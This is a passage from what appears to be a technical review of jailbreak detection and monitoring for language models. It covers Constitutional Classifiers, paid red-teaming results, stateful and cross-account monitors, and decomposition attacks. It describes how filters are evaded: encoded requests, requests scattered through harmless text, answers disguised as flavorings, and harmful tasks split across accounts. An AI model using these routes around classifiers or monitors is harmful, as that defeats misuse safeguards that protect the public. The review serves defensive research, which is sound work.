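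The monitor depends on the moderation service recognising harmful answers. Adaptive TAP usually found a harmful answer that such a service passed, and the monitor would never examine a wrapper whose answers all passed. The monitor also raises false alarms, because Mistral sometimes answers harmful requests that have no jailbreak around them, and the moderation service sometimes flags harmless text because of words such as "wound" or "abuse". Piet and colleagues suggest using the monitor to bring possible new attacks to human analysts.

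They tested both tools on prompts made by two automated searches, GCG and AutoDAN, neither of which had supplied any prompts to the dataset. Among the prompts that produced harmful answers, the detection rates were:

| Attack | Self-trained detector | Active monitor |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 14% | 79% |
| AutoDAN | 10% | 51% |

The same self-trained detector catches 99.8% of the hand-written jailbreaks at a 1% false positive rate. Retraining it on its own labels would probably make it worse at catching the other attacks, because it would label about nine in ten of them harmless. The monitor missed attacks mainly because of its second step, in which GPT-4o-mini had trouble separating a request from gibberish.

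The monitor could in principle supply the detector with new examples, but there is little evidence that it finds jailbreaks the detector misses in ordinary use. Piet and colleagues report that 57% of the detector's misses produced harmful answers and that the monitor could detect 75% of those. These percentages are consistent with only seven missed jailbreaks, where four produced harmful answers and the monitor caught three of the four.

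### Leaving attacks out of the training data

Most jailbreak datasets have no dates, so a developer can't test on later attacks. The simplest alternative is to shuffle the data and set aside a random part for testing. This makes a detector look better than it is when the data contain many versions of the same few attacks.

The 3,000 prompts in the JailbreakChat sample come from at most 76 wrappers, so each wrapper appears about 40 times on average. If a developer trains a detector on a random 80% of the prompts and tests it on the rest, a wrapper with *n* copies is absent from the training data only if every copy lands in the test set. The probability of that is about $0.2^n$, or one in ten million for ten copies. The test would therefore measure only whether the detector recognises familiar wrappers with new requests inside.

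A stricter method removes a whole type of attack from the training data and tests on that type. Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, used both methods on the same classifier, a fine-tuned BERT model. On random splits it caught 98.3% of jailbreaks. They then left out one persuasion strategy at a time:

| Strategy left out of training | Detection rate |
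|---|---|
| Playing a character | 96% |
| Posing as a superior model | 100% |
| Claiming administrator-style access | 100% |
| Simulating a jailbroken model | 96% |
| Arguing that ethics requires an answer | 92% |

These results are less reassuring than they look because the strategies overlap. Three of the five belong to a group that Hawkins and colleagues call privilege escalation, so the training data always included strategies similar to the one left out. Ethical arguments, which had the fewest similar strategies, also had the lowest detection rate. In addition, a classifier with little more than 80% accuracy assigned many of the strategy labels, so some examples of the left-out strategy probably stayed in the training data.

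LlamaGuard, a filter Xin and colleagues also tested, blocked far fewer unsafe prompts when they were disguised. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) disguised each of 100 plainly worded unsafe prompts in three ways. LlamaGuard blocked 72% of the plain versions, but only 50% when a template broke the request into pieces, 20% when CodeChameleon hid it in a programming task, and 12% when an encoding turned it into a string of letters and digits.

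The two studies can both be right, because some attacks are much less familiar than others. A new role-play still uses much of the vocabulary of old ones. In Hawkins and colleagues' data, words such as "OpenAI", "ethical" and "guidelines" were common in jailbreaks, and a classifier can use them to recognise a strategy that wasn't in its training data. Encoding removes all such words, so a filter that can't decode the text can't recognise the request, even if it would do so in plain text.

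Detectors may do better if they check the model's answer as well as the prompt. Xin and colleagues found that LlamaGuard stopped 80% of CodeChameleon attacks on Mistral-7B when it checked both, compared with the 20% it stopped here from the prompt alone. The requests and the versions of the filter may have differed, so checking the answer may not explain the whole gap.

*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* applies a similar test to detectors for images and text. It takes three families of attack from JailBreakV-28K, using two for training and the third only for testing. It adds attacks and harmless inputs from other sources, with as many harmless inputs as attacks overall.

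The paper's own detectors read the protected model's activations at a middle layer. A small network, trained to push harmless and harmful examples apart, reduces each activation to 256 numbers. The version called MCD then computes

$$s(x)=\min_h d_h(x)-\min_m d_m(x)$$

where $d_h$ is the Mahalanobis distance from the input to a group of harmless examples and $d_m$ the distance to a group of harmful ones. A high score means that the input is closer to something harmful. At the best of three layers, judged by AUROC, MCD caught 97.2% of attacks on the model LLaVA and 98.2% on Qwen2.5-VL.

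It also flagged 15.2% and 24.2% of harmless inputs, using a threshold chosen on part of the training data. The detection rates cover the whole mixture of attacks, so they don't separately measure performance on the attack family left out of training.

### Learning only what is normal

Some developers teach a detector what harmless inputs look like and have it flag anything that deviates, so they don't have to choose attacks to train it on. JailDAM, the detector that Nian and colleagues compared with JailGuard, does this for pictures and text without using the protected model.

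JailDAM starts with a memory of harmful concepts. GPT-4o reads a content policy and lists about 40 concepts for each category of harm, such as "data breaches" under privacy. CLIP, a model that places texts and images in a common space, converts each concept into an embedding. For an input with embedding *E*, JailDAM compares it with the matrix *P* of stored concepts:

$$z=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{E P^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)$$

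Here *d* is the length of an embedding, and softmax turns the similarities into positive shares that add up to 1. JailDAM computes these shares separately for the text and the picture, then joins them. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it, learns to rebuild these shares for harmless inputs. If it rebuilds a new input's shares badly, JailDAM flags the input.

In an invented example with three concepts, harmless inputs usually have shares near (0.35, 0.33, 0.32), and the autoencoder learns to rebuild similar patterns. An attack has shares of (0.80, 0.10, 0.10), which the autoencoder rebuilds as (0.45, 0.28, 0.27). The squared errors add up to 0.18, so JailDAM flags the attack. But a harmless medical scan might have equally unusual shares, such as (0.10, 0.75, 0.15), and JailDAM would flag it too.

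JailDAM also updates its memory while in use. It removes the concept that inputs have matched least often and replaces it with what remains of the new input's embedding after subtracting a weighted mixture of the closest concepts. No person checks whether the input was harmful. The paper is inconsistent about when this update happens. In its overview diagram, the memory is updated when an input matches it poorly, but in its method section, the memory is updated when the match is strong.

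With updates, JailDAM's AUROC rose from 0.904 to 0.947 on MM-SafetyBench, from 0.838 to 0.945 on FigStep and from 0.853 to 0.873 on JailBreakV-28K. The paper's main results list higher values for FigStep (0.961) and JailBreakV-28K (0.947), so the size of the gain is uncertain.

Those tests took all their harmless questions from one benchmark, MM-Vet, so a detector could do well just by recognising MM-Vet. The paper on contrastive scoring found that, with the same kind of training and test data, a plain Mahalanobis distance between an input's activations and those of MM-Vet questions had an AUROC of 0.994.

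JailDAM's precision fell from 95% to 57% when the paper's tests included unfamiliar harmless inputs, such as questions about medical scans. Its AUROC, which doesn't depend on the ratio of harmful to harmless inputs, fell from 0.91 to 0.71. JailDAM still caught 95% of the attacks, but it had trouble telling harmful inputs from merely unusual ones.

Comparing an input with harmful examples as well as harmless ones reduces this problem. For example, if a scan is 9 away from the nearest harmless group and 11 away from the nearest harmful one, a detector that flags anything more than 5 from the harmless groups will flag it. The contrastive score is 9 − 11 = −2, which suggests the input is harmless. In the test with a left-out attack family, giving JailDAM a second autoencoder trained on harmful inputs raised its AUROC from 0.789 to 0.915.

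The comparison can also miss unusual attacks, since a jailbreak at the same distances would get the same score of −2 and might pass. The contrastive detectors failed on attacks that spread a harmful request over several turns of conversation, but improved dramatically once they had five to ten examples.

*Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that uses harmful examples only in its first stage. In that stage, a simple classifier at each layer of the protected model learns to tell safe requests from plainly unsafe ones. For a new input, the classifiers produce a profile of how unsafe it looks at each layer. An autoencoder trained only on safe profiles then flags profiles it can't reconstruct. Jailbreak profiles tend to fall between the safe and unsafe ones, which suggests that an attack can change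 the model's answer while leaving traces in earlier layers.

Liang and colleagues' detector had an AUROC of at least 0.9997 on five kinds of attack and three models, although it was trained without any jailbreaks. The earlier detectors in the same test were much less consistent. With LLaVA, GradSafe had an AUROC of 1.000 on one attack and 0.056 on another, where it ranked nearly all the attacks as safer than the harmless inputs. An average over attacks would hide this failure. The harmless inputs used in training still limit how general the near-perfect scores are, because the autoencoder learned what counts as normal from 320 safe inputs drawn from one collection of questions about images.

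AdaptiveGuard, which Yang and colleagues built in response to LlamaGuard's failures, treats unfamiliar prompts as possible new attacks and updates a small part of its weights for each one. Like RTV, it counts a prompt as unfamiliar if it is far, in Mahalanobis distance, from both safe and unsafe prompts. In its developers' tests, it marked 95.5% of the jailbreaks as unfamiliar, and 96.8% of the prompts it marked were jailbreaks. It needed a median of two updates to reach its best performance against a new attack, compared with four for LlamaGuard.

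Yang and colleagues included some jailbreaks in AdaptiveGuard's training as examples of unfamiliar prompts, so it had more help than a detector that learns only from ordinary requests. The 96.8% also depends on how many of the unfamiliar prompts in the test were harmless. When a company launches in a new country or adds a feature, ordinary customers will send it many unfamiliar prompts, and a detector that learns to block whatever is new could learn to block them.

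## Constitutional Classifiers: a deployed filter tested by paid attackers

Anthropic protects some of its Claude models with Constitutional Classifiers, a filter that blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Like the other detectors in this report, it judges each conversation on its own. Outsiders have spent thousands of hours attacking it for money, and most of them failed, which is the best evidence that a detector of this kind can make attacks much harder.

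Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) introduced the filter in *Constitutional Classifiers* to stop universal jailbreaks, which they define as methods that reliably get detailed, specific answers to the vast majority of harmful questions in a domain. They worry less about single answers because a beginner trying to make a weapon needs correct answers to many questions and can't tell which answers are wrong.

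### From written rules to a trained filter

The "constitution" is a list, in plain language, of the kinds of content to block and to allow. The list for chemical weapons blocks advice on purifying restricted chemicals, for example, and allows explanations of high-school chemistry. Sharma and colleagues turn the list into training data as follows:

1. A language model without safety training writes questions about every item on the list, then answers them. Another model removes any refusals.
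2. Software translates and rewords this material, and rewrites some of it in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. A language model reads descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and invents new attacks.
4. The researchers add a large pool of harmless text and train the classifiers on the whole collection.

To cover a new danger, a developer can rewrite the list and generate new data without waiting for real attacks to accumulate. Piet and colleagues found that a detector trained on last month's jailbreaks goes out of date. Generating new data this way only partly avoids that problem, because steps 2 and 3 both start from known techniques.

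### Scoring an answer while the model writes it

The original system has two classifiers, both adapted from large language models, whereas the trained filters that Nasr and colleagues beat were adapted from small BERT models. The input classifier reads the prompt, and the output classifier reads only the answer. An attacker can try to fool the output classifier by having the model write in code, but the prompt then has to explain the code, so Sharma and colleagues trained the input classifier to block such prompts.

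Chatbots normally show an answer word by word. A filter that waited for the full answer would either delay it or act after the user had read it. The output classifier instead gives a new score after every token, estimating from the text so far whether the complete answer will be harmful. For an answer of *T* tokens, training minimises

$$\sum_{T'=1}^{T}\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\;p(y=1\mid t_{1:T'})\big)$$

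plus a term that keeps the classifier good at predicting text. Here *y* is 1 if the full answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, $p(y=1\mid t_{1:T'})$ is the classifier's estimate after *T′* tokens, and the loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}$ grows as the estimate moves away from *y*. If the score passes the threshold at any token, the system stops the answer there.

This makes long, detailed answers harder to extract, because the score has to stay below the threshold throughout. It works only if the system stops a harmful answer early enough. In a test on 10,000 attacks, Sharma and colleagues' system blocked 96.7%, but in 117 cases (1.17%) the answer already contained harmful information when the output classifier stopped it. During the paid testing, a software error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after a flag, which was enough to make one attack look like a universal jailbreak.

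### Two rounds of paid attacks

Sharma and colleagues first offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a prototype. About 183 people actively took part, and they knew the system's architecture. Based on usage logs, they spent an estimated 4,700 hours on it, with a plausible range of 3,200 to 7,400. Each attack had to get the model to answer ten harmful questions, and an answer counted if it contained at least half as much of the relevant detail as answers from a model without safeguards.

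None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, and nine contained answers to more than six. When the answers had to match the unprotected model's level of detail, no report had more than five, and the most successful attacker had six across all their reports. In many of the highest-scoring reports, attackers had exploited the grading by watering down the questions or by getting very long answers that gained points through length.

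Sharma and colleagues re-ran a random tenth of the prompts from this programme to see which parts of the system mattered. The attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against the model's safety training alone, 2% with the input classifier added and 0.5% with both classifiers. The 14% rate is low because many of the attackers had already weakened their questions to get past the filter.

However, the thousands of hours of red teaming in the paper's title tested a prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. Refusing that much gives a filter a large advantage over attackers, but no company could sell a chatbot that used such a filter.

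The improved version used smaller classifiers, a longer list of allowed content and new thresholds. Sharma and colleagues tested it on a fixed collection of chemical weapons attacks that used techniques kept out of the training data. The attack success rate fell from 86% without the classifiers to 4.4% with them. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, they also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which wasn't statistically significant. If that estimate is right and one request in 1,000 is an attack, about one in five blocked requests would be an attack. The same calculation for JailGuard gave one in 160.

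In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a version that guarded against questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's web report *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which shares its title with the paper, nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days. Four entrants did so on the sixth and seventh days. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and that another had come close, and it paid the four a total of $55,000. The 339 participants who got an answer to at least one question had together spent about 3,700 hours.

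The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to test it in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. However, Anthropic announced the prizes only on the third day, so the five days without a winner may be partly because few people were trying hard at the start.

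### Does only a universal jailbreak count?

The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that Anthropic set a single universal jailbreak as the goal. He argued that an attack that gets answers to only some of the questions would still expose worrying gaps. The nine reports with answers to more than six of ten questions describe such attacks, but a headline of "no universal jailbreak" leaves them out.

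Sharma and colleagues defend their focus with a simple model of a project that needs *N* steps. They assume that each step succeeds 95% of the time with fully detailed help and 50% of the time with half the detail. Based on the most successful person in the paid programme, they give an attacker a 60% chance of full detail on each question and a 40% chance of half. The chance of completing a step is then

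$$0.6\times 0.95+0.4\times 0.5=0.77$$

The chance of finishing ten steps falls from 60% with an unprotected model to 7% with the filter. For 50 steps, the filter reduces the chance by a factor of tens of thousands.

The model assumes that an attacker gets one try at each step and can't recover from a bad answer, though Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that real people could ask again. It also assumes the attacker is a beginner who needs help with everything. A trained chemist who is stuck on one step needs only one answer, so a partial jailbreak may be enough. Willison's objection is therefore strongest for skilled attackers, and the definition makes most sense for the beginners Anthropic had in mind.

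### Judging the question and answer together

Further testing exposed a weakness in using separate classifiers for the prompt and the answer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that some attackers got a request past the input classifier by scattering it in harmless-looking pieces through a longer text. Others had the model disguise its answer. In one case described in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the model referred to chemical reagents as food flavorings.

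An output classifier that receives only a text about flavorings can't distinguish an answer to a cook from an answer to someone using a code. More training can't solve this, because the difference is in the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the separate input and output classifiers with one "exchange classifier", which reads the prompt first and then rescores the conversation as the model writes its answer.

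The researchers paid people to attack both designs with eight questions. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. The table also includes two systems they built later that use less compute, and it shows compute relative to the original design.

| System | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Computing cost | Real traffic refused |
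|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in stages | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Internal probe, then exchange classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Attackers found vulnerabilities in the exchange classifier less than half as often per query as in the separate classifiers. Four attacks on the separate classifiers got answers to all eight questions, taking an average of 27 hours each. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did, and it took 100 hours.

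These numbers are too small to prove much on their own. If the two designs were equally hard to break, the exchange classifier would have two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities by chance about a quarter of the time. The three later systems all judge the question and answer jointly, so they can be counted together, which gives better evidence. Attackers found eight vulnerabilities in those systems in 993,000 queries. If the designs were equally hard to break, a difference at least that large in the later systems' favour would arise by chance slightly less than 5% of the time.

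Access to both sides of the conversation may still not explain the whole improvement. The exchange classifier was also a larger model than the output classifier it replaced, and the later tests used newer classifiers, some new questions and different prizes. But Cunningham and colleagues used their ordinary input classifier as the exchange classifier, without any special training, so this added access is a plausible cause.

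The exchange classifier can still miss a task that an attacker spreads over several conversations that each look harmless.

### A cheaper system

Running a large classifier on every token takes a lot of compute, so the final system starts with a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations in every layer of the protected model. The probe adds almost no compute because the model has already calculated those activations. It sends the most suspicious 5.5% or so of traffic to an exchange classifier, and the system combines the two scores with nearly equal weights. The system can tolerate many false alarms from the probe because a flag leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

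Training the probe to score unfinished answers raises a problem. Two answers may begin with the same harmless sentences before one of them turns harmful. If training pushes every score towards the label of the full answer, it pulls the shared opening towards "harmful" in one case and "harmless" in the other. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by averaging the probe's score over 16 tokens and giving each position *t* the weight

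$$w_t=\frac{\exp(\bar z_t)}{\sum_{t'}\exp(\bar z_{t'})}$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score. In an invented example with just two positions, the harmless opening scores −3 and the harmful part scores 2. The opening then gets 0.7% of the weight and the harmful part 99.3%, so training hardly penalises the probe for treating the opening as harmless. In a harmless answer, the same formula puts most of the weight on any mistaken high score.

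The probe and the exchange classifier also tend to make different mistakes, so combining them caught more attacks than either did alone on a fixed collection of jailbreaks. Anthropic says internal activations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than a model's output. But about half the time, Derya and Sunar's attacker changed the readings that JBShield relied on, which is a reason for caution. That attacker had white-box access, however, while the people who tested Anthropic's system could only send it prompts, as an ordinary customer would.

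The paid attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. Anthropic estimates that the system increases computation by about 1%. The company also reports that refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but these figures come from different measurements. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the original design refused 0.073% of real traffic, so the comparable fall is about a third.

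The paid tests probably overstate how well these systems resist the best attackers. No participant found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system either, but Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the programme found one, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### Broken, or expensive to break

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has also attacked filters of this kind. In February 2026, its researchers Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* that a fully automated black-box attack got past deployed classifiers, including Anthropic's, but triggered many flags while it was being developed. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) confirms the evasion on later Claude models.

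The filter therefore failed by the standard of a cipher. AISI says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. Once somebody has found a universal jailbreak, they can share or sell it, and others can use it without any skill until the company notices and fixes the problem.

There is also good evidence that filters make jailbreaks take longer to find. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies reported that AISI needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse, but only about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. The model was the same, so its general ability can't explain the difference. Davies attributes such gains to companies' effort, including separate classifiers like these. The comparison also shows that the protection is narrow, because a filter trained on weapons questions does little about anything else.

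Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) compared companies more recently in *AI Security Leaderboard*. In July 2026 they tried 1,000 random combinations of known techniques on each model and estimated the average cost of finding a jailbreak that worked more than 75% of the time in at least one dangerous domain. It was about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found no such jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, even when experts chose another 500 combinations. They tested complete products, so the result doesn't show how much of the resistance comes from classifiers. They also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, the kind AISI used.

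Disguising a request can also make the answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks on Claude Opus 4 with graduate-level science questions, and accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one attack and to 32% with the other. However, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* found that the automated attack caused little loss in accuracy, so defenders can't count on this effect every time.

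The filter seems to have made an easy attack laborious and visible. This helps against people who would give up after an afternoon, but much less against a determined group or anyone who can obtain a finished jailbreak. Against them, the flags may help more than the added hours, because they give the company a chance to notice the search before it succeeds. Anthropic suggests investigating users who repeatedly set off its classifiers, which requires keeping a record of flags across conversations.

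## Judging requests together instead of one by one

A system that stores the flags raised by an attacker's earlier attempts can act on them, whereas an isolated-sample detector has no memory and so ignores them.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose each rewording of an attack has a 1% chance of passing the detector, whatever happened to the earlier ones. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts passes is

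$$1-(1-0.01)^n$$

which is 63% for 100 attempts and 95% for 300. A detector that catches 99% of attacks therefore gives little protection against somebody who can keep trying. But the attacker sets off 99 flags on average before the first success. If the company closes an account at its fifth flag, the attacker gets through only if one of the first five attempts passes, and the chance of that is 4.9%.

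Real attempts aren't independent. Some attacks may have no version that passes. If one attack in ten passes 10% of the time and the others never do, the average is still 1%, but even 300 attempts succeed for only about 10% of attacks. Attackers also learn from their failures, which helps them. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, allow for both by writing the chance of success within *R* attempts as

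$$1-\prod_{j=1}^{R}(1-a_j)$$

where $a_j$ is the chance that attempt *j* passes, given that all the earlier ones failed. If that chance starts at 1% and rises by a tenth of a percentage point with each attempt, 50 attempts succeed 83% of the time, compared with 39% if it stays at 1%.

Davies and colleagues recommend monitoring requests in batches because an attacker may need many attempts to learn how to get past a detector. Their automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers took about 660,000 queries, on accounts exempt from bans.

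### What a flag count does to ordinary users

Ordinary users get flagged too. If a detector flags 0.5% of harmless requests, a user who sends 200 can expect one flag on average. If flags are independent, about 0.4% of such users get at least five. A service that closes accounts at five flags would therefore close roughly 3,500 innocent accounts for every million such users.

In practice, some users get many more flags than others because people keep asking about the same subjects. A toxicologist asks about poisons every week, and a security engineer asks about break-ins. A user whose harmless question is blocked may also reword it and get a second flag. Suppose 2% of users work on subjects where the detector flags 10% of harmless requests, and it flags about 0.3% for everyone else. The overall rate is still 0.5%, but now about 2% of users reach five flags. Nearly all of them are the specialists,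 so a company that bans users based on their number of flags would mostly ban people with a professional reason to ask.

What the requests have in common matters as well as how many there are. Fifty slight variations on one request suggest that the user is looking for a wording that the detector will let through, but the same number of different questions about poisons may come from someone who works with them.

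### Catching the search for an adversarial image

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) applies this principle to image classifiers. Its detector looks for the search that produces an adversarial image, instead of judging each image separately. The search can be detected because a black-box attacker has to submit many nearly identical images to find out which changes help.

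The detector keeps a history of the images each account submits. A neural network turns each image into 256 numbers, so that similar-looking images get similar numbers. When a new image arrives, the detector computes its average distance to the 50 most similar images in the account's history, and flags the image if that distance is below a threshold. The company then bans the account and clears the history. Chen and colleagues measured how many accounts an attacker would use up to make one adversarial image for a CIFAR-10 classifier.

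| Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Accounts used up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary attack, unmodified | 100% | 14,720 | 288 |
| NES, unmodified | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 |
| NES, images disguised by changing brightness | 55% | 13,500 | 264 |
| NES, images disguised by a trained network | 76% | 13,400 | 97 |

NES tests many small random pixel changes to estimate which ones would help the attack, while the boundary attack moves along the border between two labels. The last two rows show adaptive attacks, which alter each image before sending it so that the queries look less alike.

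The detector needs 50 earlier images for comparison, so it can't flag an account before its 51st query. In the first three rows, the number of accounts is almost exactly the number of queries divided by 51, so the detector caught those attacks about as early as it could. The trained network raised the number of queries per account to about 138, which weakened the detector considerably, but an attacker would still need 97 accounts for one image.

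The false positive rate is less certain. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the training images if a user sent them all in random order. Real users can send images that are much more alike, such as frames from a fixed security camera, and these might look just like an attack.

The defence also relies on accounts being costly, since an attacker could easily use up 97 of them if they were nearly free. Later detectors such as Blacklight therefore compared each image with recent queries from all users, and rejected suspicious queries instead of banning the sender. The Blacklight paper reported that none of the attacks it tested succeeded.

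Feng, Fawaz and colleagues then attacked four detectors with memory, including Blacklight and the 2019 design, in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023). Their adaptive attacks succeeded almost 100% of the time against each of the four, up from almost 0% against the best defence. The attacks used rejections to learn how similar two queries could be without triggering the detector. Detectors with memory therefore still need adaptive testing.

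Chen and colleagues suggested delaying bans so that an attacker can't tell which query caused one. In one version of their scheme, the delay gives the attacker at most 10% more queries per account.

### Harmful tasks divided into harmless pieces

Repeated jailbreak attempts can raise many flags, but a decomposition attack may raise none, because the attacker splits a harmful task into requests that each look innocent and then combines the answers. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) give the example of fraudulent job applicants, whom OpenAI reported in 2025. The applicants used language models for cover letters and interview answers, as many honest applicants do.

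Brown and colleagues tested such attacks on 50 multiple-choice biology questions that safety-trained models usually refuse and weak models usually get wrong. A weak model without safeguards split each question into parts, sent them to a strong model and used the answers to choose an option. When asked directly, GPT-5 gave the right answer 1.3% of the time because it refused nearly every question. The best of four jailbreak methods raised this to 18.7%, and decomposition raised it to 50.6%. The weak model alone did about as well as random guessing, so part of the 50.6% may be luck, but luck probably doesn't explain most of the gain over the jailbreaks.

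The pieces of divided tasks were also harder to detect than jailbreak prompts. LlamaGuard had an AUROC of 0.60 on the pieces and 0.71 on jailbreak prompts. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised these scores to 0.76 and 0.89.

Brown and colleagues then judged users instead of prompts. A detector that read only a user's latest requests failed when the attacker mixed in many harmless ones, because the harmful pieces were no longer among the latest. They therefore kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts, however old, and had a language model judge them together. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, AUROC rose from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86 for users. With the trained LlamaGuard, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79.

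Padding still caused many false alarms. LlamaGuard's AUROC of 0.76 on single prompts means that a harmless prompt outscores a harmful one 24% of the time. If a user sends 400 prompts and 20 of them are pieces of a harmful task, then on average about 91 of the 380 harmless prompts would outrank any given harmful piece, three times as many as the 30 places can hold. A better judge wouldn't catch the pieces that miss those places, because they never reach it.

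### Monitoring across accounts

Brown and colleagues' 2025 defence assumes that a company can trace all of a user's requests to one account, but attackers can open several. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) cites a case that Anthropic reported in November 2025, in which attackers used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about thirty targets. They used outside software to split the operation into small tasks that looked like defensive security work. Anthropic identified the operation later by piecing together evidence from separate sessions.

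To study this kind of attack, Brown and colleagues had a weaker model plan a hacking exercise and give each piece to a separate GPT-5.2 agent as an ordinary engineering job. The weaker model solved none of the hardest exercises alone with a standard agent set-up, but up to 40% with the agents' help. At modest false positive rates, a monitor that read one conversation at a time caught these attacks about a fifth as often as it caught attacks that split the task within a single conversation.

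Their defence compares conversations from different accounts as they happen:

1. An ordinary monitor scores each request for suspicion, from 0 to 1.
2. The system turns the conversation so far into an embedding and adds it to the most similar cluster of earlier conversations, or starts a new cluster if none is close enough.
3. Each cluster keeps its most suspicious conversations, without duplicates.
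4. If the new request looks suspicious enough by itself, or several moderately suspicious conversations have accumulated in its cluster, a language model reads them together and decides whether to refuse the request.

Comparing a request with the clusters' centres is much quicker than comparing it with every earlier conversation. About 99% of requests had almost no extra delay, because the language model in the last step rarely ran.

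The table compares this monitor with one that judges conversations separately. An attack counts as caught if the monitor refuses any of its requests.

| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Separate | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Separate | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

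Memory clearly helped, but not enough to make automatic refusal practical. A 1.47% false positive rate means refusing about 400 of the 27,200 harmless conversations, when there were only 272 attack conversations. The harmless traffic came from collections of coding-agent and web tasks, so the rate for real customers could differ. Live traffic would probably also contain far more than 100 harmless conversations for each attack, and the monitor's advantage shrank as the harmless traffic grew.

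Six people with white-box access then spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor, using 1,159 user IDs. They found ways to keep related requests from being grouped and to make the monitor raise more false alarms, and Brown and colleagues changed the design in response.

The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks during the exercise. People reused variations of the same jailbreak under different user IDs, and the monitor flagged them more often as related attempts accumulated. More text within one conversation didn't have the same effect beyond the first few thousand tokens. Comparing attempts across user IDs is therefore an advantage over what Wang and colleagues call session-level detection, which reads only a single conversation in full.

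### When a service can't tell who is working together

*TwinGate* (2026) argues that attackers can erase a session-level monitor's memory by spreading their requests over several sessions or identities. Its detector uses no account information and instead searches all users' earlier requests for ones with a similar purpose. The paper reports that it did much better than earlier detectors, both those with memory and those without.

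Sun and colleagues argue that judging requests together can't work reliably if an attacker's accounts look unrelated. Suppose three accounts request pieces A, B and C of a harmful task. They may belong to one attacker who combines the answers on a private computer, or to three strangers who each have an ordinary use for one piece. If the requests, timing and account data are the same in both cases, any monitor, however capable, must treat both cases the same way, because nothing the company receives shows whether someone will combine the answers.

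They also calculated what this costs when the attacker requests each piece only once and the monitor can't tell those requests from harmless ones for the same piece. The lowest attack success rate any monitor can achieve is then

$$\max\left\{0,\;1-\frac{B}{D}\right\}$$

For a single task, *D* is the number of harmless requests for its least requested piece, and *B* is the average number of harmless requests that the monitor blocks. Suppose a task has four pieces and 25 harmless users ask for each. To be certain of stopping the attack, the monitor has to pick one piece and block everyone who asks for it, which blocks 25 of the 100 harmless requests. If it may block only 1% of harmless requests on average, it can do this for one attack in 25, so 96% of attacks succeed.

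Account history can improve these odds. If harmless requests come from established accounts and the attacker's from new ones, the monitor can block newcomers. In one simulation, this stopped every attack while blocking about 0.8% of the harmless requests. But to stop an attacker who retries, the monitor must block every retry, including those from harmless newcomers. With false blocks limited to 1%, attackers succeeded 37% of the time with two attempts at each piece and 92% with sixteen.

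Sun and colleagues tested ten policies, including one that did nothing, on 91 programming tasks that commercial models refuse. The tasks broke down into 365 pieces, and the test included 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces. Each policy was allowed to block at most 1% of these harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated requests. On kinds of task that had not been used to build the defences, every policy that stayed within the limits let at least 99% of attacks succeed on the first attempt and all of them by the second.

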